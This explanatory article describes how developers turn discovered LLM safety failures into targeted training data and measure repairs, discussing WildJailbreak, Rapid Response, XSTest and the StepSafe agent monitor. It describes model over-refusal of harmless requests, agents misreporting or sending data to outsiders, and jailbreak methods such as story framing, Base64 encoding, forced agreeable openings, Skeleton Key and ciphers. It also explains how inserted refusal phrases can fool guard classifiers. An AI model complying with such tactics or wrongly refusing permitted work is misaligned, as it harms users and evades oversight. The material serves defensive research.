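# Turning discovered failure categories into targeted safety training data

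## From a described failure to a training set, and how to tell whether the repair worked

A large language model learns from a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers then add safety training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as one for a working poison recipe. Even so, red teams (people or programs that try to provoke bad behavior) and auditors keep finding cases where a model does what its developers wanted it to refuse, and more cases appear in the logs of ordinary conversations. Many of these cases share a pattern that someone can describe.

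A failure category is a set of inputs that fit one description and on which a model tends to behave unsafely. One category is harmful requests framed as scenes in a story. An instance is a single input in the category, such as a request for a scene in which a chemist dictates a working poison recipe to his apprentice. The failure rate is the share of test inputs on which the model behaves unsafely. Researchers usually call it the attack success rate when the inputs are deliberate attacks. To repair a category, developers create targeted training data by writing or collecting examples of the category and pairing them with the responses they want, then train the model on the pairs. The repair may cover only the examples somebody happened to find, or it may make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar.

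### The loop, from description to new attack

To repair a failure, developers describe its category, gather examples, write the responses they want, and add harmless examples that look similar. They mix these with ordinary training data, fine-tune the model, test it, attack it again, and repeat the process.

A failure description can be too broad or too narrow. "Stories" covers every harmless novel, while "chemists with apprentices" misses nearly all of the failures. A usable description names both the harm (working instructions) and the wrapper (a fictional scene), and it helps to describe similar content that is permitted. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for chemical weapons that list restricted content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, alongside permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. They used these rules to train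 a guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. They didn't change the answering model, but the method of turning a written category into training data is the same.

People can write instances by hand or pull them from logs, but a handful of examples is rarely enough for a training set, so developers often have another model generate more. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model without harmlessness training to write requests across their categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then expanded the set by translating and paraphrasing examples, changing the system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and applying known jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get around a model's safeguards). For the story category, developers would similarly vary the genre, the narrator, the language and the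 harmful information sought, because the model can mistake any feature shared by all the failing examples for the reason to refuse.

Each instance needs a response for the model to imitate, and the wording of that response can also affect how often the model answers harmless questions. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the usual reply into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons for refusing, then trained small open models on one part or both, using the same 256 harmful requests each time. They tested the models on the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of them after training on both parts and 71% after training on the reasons alone. In a further comparison, it answered 80% when the reasons named the requested act and 66% when they referred only to "such a request". Safety declined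 only slightly when the reasons were used alone, with compliance staying at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rising from 2% to 6% on another.

The next examples to add are benign counterparts, which are harmless inputs that share the surface form of a failing one and should get a normal answer. One example is a scene in which the chemist teaches his apprentice to make soap. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening it legally. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that initially had almost no refusal behavior. After training on harmful requests and refusals alone, the model refused all the harmless versions, up from under 4%.

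The same authors then compared two sets of harmless training data, one with about 22,000 generic instructions and the other with 248 examples matched to the harmful ones. With the generic data, the model refused 99.85% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult harmless look-alikes, and 95.75% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With the matched data, it refused 59.21% and 0.99%. The matched data gave a somewhat weaker defense against SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from a starting rate of 85.71% to 7.95%, compared with 1.36% for the generic data. Matching clearly mattered more than volume here, but the model trained on matched data still refused more than three times as many hard look-alikes as it had before any safety training (16.83%). WildJailbreak, a later case, builds this pairing of harmful and harmless inputs into a large dataset.

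Ordinary training data keep the model from learning that refusal is the answer to everything. Kim and Kim mixed their 256 safety examples with 1,024 general instructions. Xue and colleagues set the balance through a weight α between 0 and 1:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the wanted responses. At α = 1, the loss includes only the refusals. Lowering α to 0.2 cut refusals of the sanitized requests from 100% to about 71%, which is better but still poor.

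The training takes one of a few standard forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given responses to given inputs. Preference optimization, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to favor the better of two responses. Either can use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Kim and Kim used a memory-saving version of LoRA.

Before looking at safety, developers usually run a capability check, which tests whether the repair has lowered general skills such as mathematics or following instructions. Kim and Kim found that Llama's average score across six benchmarks ranged from 53.25 to 54.08 depending on the response type, and called the differences negligible. But an average can hide a large change on one benchmark. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the same model scored 52.34 after training on both parts and 46.53 after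 training on reasons alone. The same change raised Mistral-7B's MMLU score by about four points, so Llama's drop is more likely noise than damage, but a developer who tested only one model would not know that.

The last step is to search the repaired model for new failures, because replaying the old prompts tests only whether the model now handles those prompts. Any failures the search finds are described and used to start the next round. Some teams, such as those behind Microsoft's Phi-3 models, repeat this cycle many times.

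### Why a repair can miss most of its category

Fine-tuning favors any rule that produces the wanted responses on the training examples. Suppose every harmful story in the training set contains dialogue between a teacher and a pupil, and none of the harmless stories do. The rule "refuse when a teacher instructs a pupil" then fits the data as well as "refuse when the scene would include working instructions for causing harm". A model that learns the first rule will pass a test made of similar stories, but it will write a poison recipe when someone asks for it as a letter in a novel, and refuse to write a harmless lesson in a cookery school.

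Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called the broader problem mismatched generalization, which is now its usual name. Pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, covers far more ground than safety training, so a model has abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse. Their clearest example is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding well enough to follow encoded instructions, and it answered harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English. Attacks based on this analysis succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the red-teaming work of OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of prompt that earlier safety training had specifically addressed. The models date from 2023, but the diagnosis still appears in recent work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement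 Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting the patterns it contains, and tests whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

Wei and colleagues also identify a different cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. For instance, an attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's", which makes a refusal unlikely to follow. A story frame may involve both causes, because the instruction to stay in character pushes the model to comply and the safety data may not cover that kind of story. Adding more examples is a natural remedy for missing coverage but a less obvious one for competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the way developers train models and do not expect larger models to resolve.

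Language-processing researchers faced the same difficulty before chatbots were common and developed a way to diagnose it. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) studied challenge sets, which are collections of altered test questions that existing models answered badly. They trained a model further on a small number of challenge examples, then tested it on new examples from both the challenge set and the original task. If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness lies deeper in the model. If the original score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score, training on the challenge set pushes the model toward something that contradicts its earlier training.

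All three results occurred. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and some of its challenge sets added an irrelevant phrase such as "and true is true". For two of these sets, 100 examples were enough for one model to close over 90% of the performance gap without losing the original skill. Training on misspelled words helped little. On a numerical reasoning set, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but the original score dropped substantially. A model can't learn arithmetic from 100 sentences, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score above 80% on the set. In 35% of the examples, for instance, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct answer. In a reading-comprehension set, the misleading sentence always came at the end of the passage, so a model could improve by ignoring last sentences.

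A quickly closed gap is thus weak evidence that a model has learned the category. This caution matters more when people use challenge sets to fix models as well as test them, as *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) does for question answering. It also applies to guard classifiers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited two widely used guard training sets and found that, among responses to harmful prompts, refusal phrases appeared almost exclusively in those labeled harmless. Guards can learn to rely on the phrase instead of the content, and inserting a refusal phrase into a harmful response could flip the verdict to harmless. Adding more data with the same skew would strengthen this reliance.

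Current models' refusals evidently depend at least partly on what a request asks for, not just on its topic words. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases. A separate test is needed to determine whether a narrow repair teaches that distinction.

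### Four distances from the training data

Such a test uses several sets of inputs, each further from the training data than the last. Trained instances are the inputs the model saw during the repair. Held-out instances belong to the trained category but were not in the training data, such as new harmful scenes. Held-out variants take a form of the category that training did not include, such as the same harmful information presented as stage directions, a video-game quest or a character's diary. Other categories are different failures, such as giving in when a user insists on a falsehood.

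For each set, one can work out the share of failures removed:

share removed = (failure rate before − failure rate after) / failure rate before

The table applies it to an invented repair of the story category. No real model produced these numbers.

| Test set | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained instances | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Held-out instances | 40% | 6% | 85% |
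| Held-out variants | 40% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Other categories | 40% | 38% | 5% |

A developer who reports only the trained instances can claim to have removed 95% of failures, but the model may have done little more than memorize those instances. The 85% is real progress, since the model had not seen those inputs. The drop to 37.5%, however, suggests that it learned a good deal about the form of the training stories and less about the harm. The last row shows almost no improvement, because with 500 independently drawn prompts before and after, a change from 40% to 38% is well within sampling noise.

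The share of failures removed also doesn't show how many remain, which matters because a user who fails once can try again. If attempts were independent and each had a 25% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 76% of the time. Even at 6%, at least one of twenty would succeed about 71% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts still matter in any category where one success does the damage. The share removed is also unstable when the original failure rate was low, because a few cases can then change it substantially.

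The failure rates before and after the repair have to come from the same kind of test, with the same settings, the same judge and several samples per prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next, and this variation can be mistaken for a repair. Jordan tested six models on harmless or merely controversial prompts that had been refused, running each prompt four more times. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of the usable items, depending on the model, drew both a refusal and an answer, though those shares changed a lot with how borderline replies were counted.

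The held-out variants are the hardest set to build honestly, because someone has to decide what counts as a changed form of the category. A developer who chooses the variants after seeing the results can make a repair look as broad or as narrow as they like. Choosing them before training avoids this, but the set still can't include forms nobody has thought of, which fresh attacks are meant to find.

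### Counting the harmless requests that the model now refuses

A model that refuses everything would score 100% in every row of the table, so the other half of the test measures over-refusal, which means refusing or hedging on a request that the model should have answered. Suppose the invented repair raised over-refusal on harmless look-alikes from 3% to 9%. That would add 60,000 refusals per million look-alikes. But if only one harmless request in a hundred resembled the failing stories, and over-refusal on the rest stayed the same, the repair would add 600 refusals per million harmless requests.

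A contrast set measures over-refusal on the kinds of prompts where it is most likely. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings ("kill a Python process") and violent acts in safe settings such as video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones, to catch models that comply with anything. Röttger and colleagues found that the original Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing its system prompt cut full refusals to 14%, so a comparison before and after a repair has to use the same system prompt. They attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words that leads the model to refuse harmless requests containing them.

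The suite is also relevant to the story category, because one of its safe prompts asks for the best way to blow up a fake hospital in a film. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, though, that refusing some requests with fictional settings may be a worthwhile tradeoff if it prevents an easy jailbreak. The developer should therefore decide whether such a refusal counts as an error, and include that decision in the category's description before anyone writes training data.

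Contrast sets become outdated. In tests that Jordan ran in August 2026, six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A repaired model could therefore keep a good XSTest score while becoming much worse on harder prompts. Röttger and colleagues, who created XSTest, warned that a good score does not establish a strength, even though a failure does reveal a weakness. XSTest's prompts are also short single questions in English, and some are contrived, such as a request for James Bond's social security number.

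Samples of real user traffic instead measure how often refusals occur in actual use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, compares systems by their refusal rates in the first week after deployment. Most requests in traffic look nothing like an attack, so a repair can seem to add almost no refusals on traffic but many on a contrast set. Sharma and colleagues measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on production traffic with their chemical-weapons classifiers in place. A general user would hardly notice that increase. Chemists could meet far more refusals, because their everyday questions lie closest to the restricted content, but they send too little of the traffic to change the average much. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much a guard's score can depend on the choice of harmless inputs. The score is the share of harmful inputs that the guard blocks minus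 the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Two text guards scored 87 and 80 points with ordinary harmless inputs, and 22 and 71 points with deliberately difficult ones.

Unlike the requests in contrast sets, those in traffic have not been labeled in advance. A rise in refusals may therefore mean more mistakes or more blocked misuse, and only a review of the requests can separate the two. Refusals are also hard to recognize. Many researchers, including Xue and colleagues, search replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". On Jordan's prompts, a search for such openings put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two model judges agreed on only 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, finding 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%.

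A refusal may not come from the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, Jordan found that Anthropic's own classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would not change the classifier's blocks, which are the larger share.

Traffic can also help to show how refusals affect users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched public chat logs for nearly identical prompts that the same model had refused in one conversation and answered in another. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, a refusal clearly lowered the chance that the user sent another message, by roughly 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. Kireyev counted justified and unjustified refusals together and looked only at prompts that a moderation tool had scored as risky, so the figures do not isolate the effect of over-refusal.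 They do suggest that the effect of a refusal varies a good deal between groups of users, which an overall refusal rate cannot show.

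## Mined jailbreak tactics as training data: WildJailbreak

Public chat logs also contain thousands of attempts to get around refusals, made by users who had not been asked to attack a model. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of jailbreak tactics from these attempts, then applied the tactics to new requests to build WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 training examples. Their experiments used Llama 2, so the scores are dated, but the dataset is still used, including as a source of prompts for later repair projects such as ReSI. They also retrained their model with parts of the data left out, which helps show what each kind of example contributes to a repair.

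### From 35 tactics to 5,700

The researchers started with single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. Many flagged prompts ask for something harmful without disguising it. To remove these, the researchers gave every prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts whose answers Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified as harmful. An attack's tactics could therefore enter the list only if the attack worked on Tulu2-7B.

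They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. For each prompt in the whole collection, GPT-4 then restated the underlying request in plain words and listed the tactics in use, quoting the relevant passage and defining any tactic that was not among the 35. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, about six per prompt.

Many of the mentions described the same trick under different names, so the researchers grouped the definitions by similarity of meaning into 5,688 clusters. One cluster joins seven definitions of fictional framing, such as adding a fantasy setting to make a request seem less real. The story category from the previous section would be a single entry on the list. The total depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one, so it indicates the variety of tactics better than the number of separate weaknesses.

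Existing safety data had much less of this variety. The same analysis of 500 prompts from each of three public safety training sets found about two tactics per prompt.

### Combining tactics with requests

To write a new attack, WildTeaming takes a plain harmful request, draws several tactics at random, and has a language model rewrite the request using them. For the training data, Jiang and colleagues drew two to seven tactics from the 500 most common clusters and used GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8×7B to rewrite the requests. Choosing three tactics from 500 gives more than 20 million combinations for each request, although the model sometimes leaves out a tactic that doesn't fit.

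A rewrite can go wrong by drifting to a different request or by burying the harm so deeply that nothing harmful is left. A filter handles each problem:

- The off-topic filter uses a model that judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It discards rewrites that appear to contradict the original request.
- The low-risk filter is a classifier, built on Llama 2 7B, that discards rewrites it rates as harmless.

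In attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B, the two filters together cut the average number of attempts needed to succeed from 3.64 to 2.46. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded stayed at 95.1%.

Filtering matters more for training data, because a rewritten prompt that is no longer harmful but is still paired with a refusal teaches the model to over-refuse. The low-risk classifier matched human labels on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of adversarial ones, so WildJailbreak probably still contains some mislabeled examples.

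Random combination also produces more varied attacks than methods that refine one attack until it works. Jiang and colleagues measured the average success rate at finding between one and five distinct attacks in 30 tries. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming scored 60.1%. PAIR, in which one model keeps revising its attack in response to the target's replies, scored 44.9%. The two methods were almost level at finding a single working attack, with 79.9% and 78.6%. WildTeaming's greater variety matters because a repair needs varied examples.

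### Four kinds of training example

WildJailbreak crosses two distinctions, harmful or benign and plain or adversarial. (The paper calls plain requests "vanilla".)

| Part | Examples | Prompt | Response to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | Direct request in one of 13 risk categories | Refusal with reasons and alternatives |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | Harmless request with alarming words or a sensitive topic | Normal answer |
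| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | Plain harmful request rewritten with tactics | Same refusal as for the plain version |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | Plain benign request rewritten with tactics | Normal answer |

GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and answers. Each disguised harmful request is paired with the same refusal as its plain version, so the model is trained to respond to the underlying request.

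The benign half addresses models' tendency to refuse safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues called exaggerated safety in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They found that a few hundred safety demonstrations, just 3% of the fine-tuning data, made models like LLaMA substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks, but that too much safety training led to these mistaken refusals.

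Jiang and colleagues based the plain benign prompts on the ten types in XSTest and added harmless questions about sensitive subjects. One prompt is about how to hack through a jungle. Such prompts address refusals triggered by single words, but a model can learn little from them about jailbreaks, which are usually long and full of role-play, invented rules and claims that the model's usual limits don't apply.

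The adversarial benign prompts have all of these features without the harm. In one example, the user asks why left-handed people might face bias in some jobs, but uses code words for the group and the bias, sets up an imaginary situation, and tells the AI that it need not follow its existing protocols. The underlying question is harmless, so the training response answers it. A developer might reasonably prefer the model to object to the attempt to override its rules. Jiang and colleagues instead based the response on the underlying request, and anyone who trains on their data adopts that choice.

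Some phrases occur about equally often in the two adversarial halves, while others are much more common in one. The phrase "you are a" occurs 15,371 times in the harmful half and 17,159 times in the benign half, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart. But "I want you" occurs 9,141 times in the harmful half and only 3,424 times in the benign half, so a model could still learn to treat it as a weak sign of harm.

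### What happened when parts were missing

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. They combined 300,000 examples from Tulu2Mix, a general instruction set, with 50,000 from each part of WildJailbreak. They first removed refusals from Tulu2Mix because some of its responses began with a refusal but then complied.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed on harmful prompts and the percentage of benign prompts refused, so lower is better in every column. The plain harmful requests come from HarmBench, a standard set of attack targets, and the outside jailbreaks come from Do-Anything-Now, a collection of human-written templates.

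| WildJailbreak parts used | Plain harmful | Adversarial harmful | Outside jailbreaks | Plain benign (XSTest) | Adversarial benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Both plain parts | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
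| Both adversarial parts | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

Training on plain requests barely carried over to adversarial ones. Training on both plain parts removed 97% of the model's failures on plain harmful requests but only 19% of its failures on adversarial requests. Training on adversarial requests carried over better, removing 65% of the failures on plain requests. This is likely because every adversarial prompt contains a plain request, while plain prompts don't train the model to recognize a disguised one. The model trained only on adversarial data still complied with about one in five plain harmful requests, so a developer who trains a model to resist jailbreaks can't assume that it will refuse the same requests when they are made plainly.

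Removing the benign examples caused heavy over-refusal, but only of prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Without them, the model refused 54.4% of the adversarial benign prompts, up from 1.6% with all four parts. Refusals on XSTest rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%, an increase of three out of 250 safe prompts, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed almost all of this over-refusal. The model trained on plain harmful requests alone also refused very few adversarial benign prompts, but only because it had not learned to refuse jailbreaks. It complied with 58.2% of the adversarial harmful prompts.

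The benign examples also seem to have improved safety against jailbreaks from other sources. Adding them to the two harmful parts cut the attack success rate on those jailbreaks from 36.7% to 14.0%, and adding adversarial benign prompts to adversarial harmful ones cut it from 44.3% to 16.0%. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful prompts learns to recognize WildTeaming's style, which jailbreaks from other sources don't share. If benign prompts have the same style, the model has to learn to recognize harmful content instead. But adding the benign examples also increased the amount of training data, and Jiang and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

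"WildTeaming at Scale" concludes that all four parts of WildJailbreak are indispensable. Its experiment supports a weaker claim, because each reduced version of the dataset left out at least two parts, so the effect of removing only one is unknown. The evidence is least certain for the plain benign prompts. Adding them to safety data made up of plain harmful requests lowered XSTest refusals from 10.4% to 6.4%, but the model trained on the two adversarial parts scored 6.8% without them.

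The safety training had little effect on the model's general skills. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. A 13-billion-parameter version trained on the same data had similar failure and refusal rates.

More safety data also helped, provided it was suitable. In a separate set of runs with 150,000 general examples, adding as few as 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak made the model much safer. It took up to 60,000 to raise the average of two rates, safe responses to harmful prompts and answers to benign ones, above 95%. Training on older public safety data instead gave an attack success rate of 66.0% on plain requests, higher than with no added safety data. Those datasets contain pairs of responses in which one is merely better than the other, and Jiang and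 colleagues suspect that many of the better ones are still poor examples to imitate.

### How far the repair reached

The fall from 71.0% to 1.7% on adversarial harmful prompts was measured on requests that were not in the training data. Jiang and colleagues disguised these requests with tactics from the same 500 clusters, reworded common openings, and kept prompts that had jailbroken at least one of several other models. The test was difficult, but the model had trained on the same tactics and on text from the same attack generator.

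The Do-Anything-Now prompts are closer to held-out variants because other people wrote them by other means. The repair removed 79% of failures on these prompts, compared with 98% on WildJailbreak's own test. The remaining 14.0% failure rate is a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar jailbreaks, but even this may be optimistic because the main results use fixed collections of prompts and include no new attacks on the repaired model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their chat logs may not cover everything real users try, and that synthetic prompts carry the biases of the models that generate them.

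### Letting the model supply its own answers

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used WildJailbreak to repair models that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Such models already refuse many of its adversarial prompts, so training on those adds little. To find the useful ones, they sampled 64 responses from the target model to each of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts. Three guard classifiers voted on each response, and the share judged harmful became the prompt's difficulty:

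difficulty = number of harmful responses / 64

They kept prompts with a difficulty above 0 and below 1. A score of 0 means the model never failed, and a score of 1 means it never gave a safe response to learn from. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model. For each, they picked one of the model's own safe responses as the training target, so they didn't need another model to write refusals.

They built the benign counterparts the same way. For each adversarial benign prompt from WildJailbreak, they sampled four responses, and if the model answered at least once, they trained it on one of those answers. They then fine-tuned with LoRA on either the harder half of the harmful prompts or a random half, with or without benign prompts alternated one to one. The table gives percentages for some of these versions.

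| Model and training data | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-like benign prompts refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| 8B, hardest half + benign | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| 8B, random half + benign | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| 3B, before | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
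| 3B, hardest half + benign | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| 3B, random half + benign | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Training on harmful prompts alone nearly eliminated successful attacks but made the models refuse most prompts that looked like a jailbreak. Adding the benign counterparts reduced these refusals, though they stayed well above their original level. Choosing the hardest prompts improved safety further but also increased refusals, so selecting for difficulty shifts the balance between the two without removing the tradeoff.

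The gains on the 8B model also depended on the test. Its attack success rate on adversarial harmful prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with benign prompts, and 4.4% after training on the random half. The random-half version also refused 39.8% of WildGuardMix's jailbreak-like benign prompts, up from 20.2% before training. The 3B model's attack success rate on this dataset fell further, from 6.5% to 1.8%, after training on the hardest half with benign prompts. Gupta and colleagues did not report a capability check.

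Several differences between the two experiments may explain why one-to-one mixing left Gupta and colleagues with such high refusal rates when Jiang and colleagues had got theirs down to 1.6%. Jiang and colleagues used 50,000 adversarial benign examples and a base model that rarely refused them. Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 with models that already refused 14% to 22%, and they counted refusals with a different classifier.

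The way they selected benign answers may also have contributed. The 8B model refused adversarial benign prompts in 17.5% of sampled responses. If those refusals had been random, fewer than one prompt in a thousand would have been refused all four times. About 9% were, so the model consistently refused some harmless prompts. The method discards those prompts because the model gave no answer it could use, even though they are the ones the model most needed to learn from. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could supply safe responses to the harmful prompts on which the target model always fails. This might also work for harmless prompts that the target model always refuses.

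### Benign twins for agents that take actions

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, need a different kind of counterpart because the same action can be safe or unsafe depending on what came before. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to check each action before an agent takes it, and then to stop the agent, ask for clarification, or let it continue. This training changes only the guard model, so the equivalent of over-refusal is a false alarm that interrupts legitimate work.

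The monitor's existing training data consisted of recorded agent runs, which contained few examples of some kinds of failure. To fill the gaps, Gu and colleagues sorted violations by what rule the agent broke, what mistake it made, what harm resulted, and where the pressure to misbehave came from. They then had GPT-5.6 write 512 new unsafe runs, aiming 328 at errors the monitor had made and 184 at categories with too few examples. The new runs increased the share of violations involving faulty reporting almost eightfold, and the share in which the pressure came from an agent's stored memory 2.7-fold. Two categories, environmental harm and defective governing rules, still had almost no examples.

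Every unsafe run has a benign twin that is identical up to the step where the violation occurs. At that step one thing differs, such as a permission, a recipient or the action itself. Suppose an agent gathers salary data for a report. In the unsafe run it might email the report to an outside address, and in the twin to the payroll manager, who is allowed to see it. A monitor that raises an alarm as soon as salary data appears will wrongly flag the twin. These pairs match much more closely than the harmful and benign prompts in WildJailbreak, which share a style but ask about unrelated things.

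Gu and colleagues also used the twins to check what the monitor learned from its mistakes. When the monitor repeatedly flagged the same kind of safe step, it had to write a rule explaining why those steps were safe. They used a rule in training only if it classified as safe at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the known violations it was tested on, including unsafe counterparts of the benign twins.

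On five public benchmarks, none of which contained the new runs, the 4-billion-parameter monitor failed to step in on time in 27.6% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 20.0% of safe ones. The best earlier open monitor, StepGuard, had rates of 32.7% and 21.5%. The underlying Qwen3-4B model had rates of 33.3% and 35.9% before any of this training, so most of the improvement over it was in fewer false alarms.

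Gu and colleagues report that adding the 512 pairs lowered the rate of missed violations and let more safe runs finish. That comparison adds or removes whole pairs, so it can't show how much the twins contributed. On a test of 327 pairs of safe and unsafe runs of the same task, taken from public benchmarks, the original model judged both runs correctly in 36.4% of pairs. Supervised fine-tuning without the new runs raised this to 70.9%. The twins entered the data during reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, and this stage lowered the figure slightly to 68.2%. It reached 75.5% when the training also used the step annotations and the rules from false alarms. The twins may well have helped, since they were part of the check on those rules, but having them in the training data was evidently not enough to teach the monitor to tell safe runs from unsafe runs of the same task.

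## Blocking a class of attacks after seeing one example: Rapid Response

Jiang and colleagues had thousands of user attempts to learn from, but a developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one example is enough to block other attacks of the same kind. They doubted that any fixed defense would last, noting that attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new attacks and respond to each one quickly. Their most successful method retrains a guard classifier that screens the answering model's inputs, and none of their methods retrains the answering model itself.

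### From one jailbreak to a thousand

To build a training set, Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarized the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that applied it to the new request. Because the model's own safety training might make it refuse, they wrote the opening of its reply. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over different harmful behaviors. One resulting prompt was a question about how the hero of a thriller screenplay would create false identities, which puts it in the story category.

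Some attempts produced harmless prompts. One that was supposed to ask for a bomb kept the attack's framing but asked for a device that warns a community of an emergency. Jiang and colleagues filtered out such prompts because training on them teaches over-refusal. Peng and colleagues do not describe a filter.

They then built five defenses from the observed jailbreaks, the generated prompts and ordinary benign prompts:

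- Regular expressions are patterns that match strings of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five tries to write one for each attack, and the pattern had to match the attack without matching any prompt on a list of benign ones. The system blocks a prompt if any pattern matches.
- Guard fine-tuning uses LoRA to train Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of benign prompts.
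- The embedding defense converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a simple classifier on those numbers.
- Few-shot prompting leaves the guard untrained and shows it the five known attacks most similar to the incoming prompt.
- The defensive prompt is a short reminder of ethical principles, written by Claude, which the system adds to the end of the user's message. It is the only one of the five that acts through the answering model.

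### Six strategies, each with a variant held back

Peng and colleagues compared the defenses on their benchmark, RapidResponseBench. It contains six attack strategies, each with a version that the defenses may learn from and a changed version that is withheld from them.

| Strategy | Form available for training | Held-out variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model keeps revising the attack until it works | Adds translated words, random characters and misspellings |
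| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an unfinished table or Python script | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin with an agreeable phrase |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of the model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation step by step to a harmful topic | Encodes the user's messages in Base64 or "leetspeak" |
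| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers | Encodes it in Morse code |

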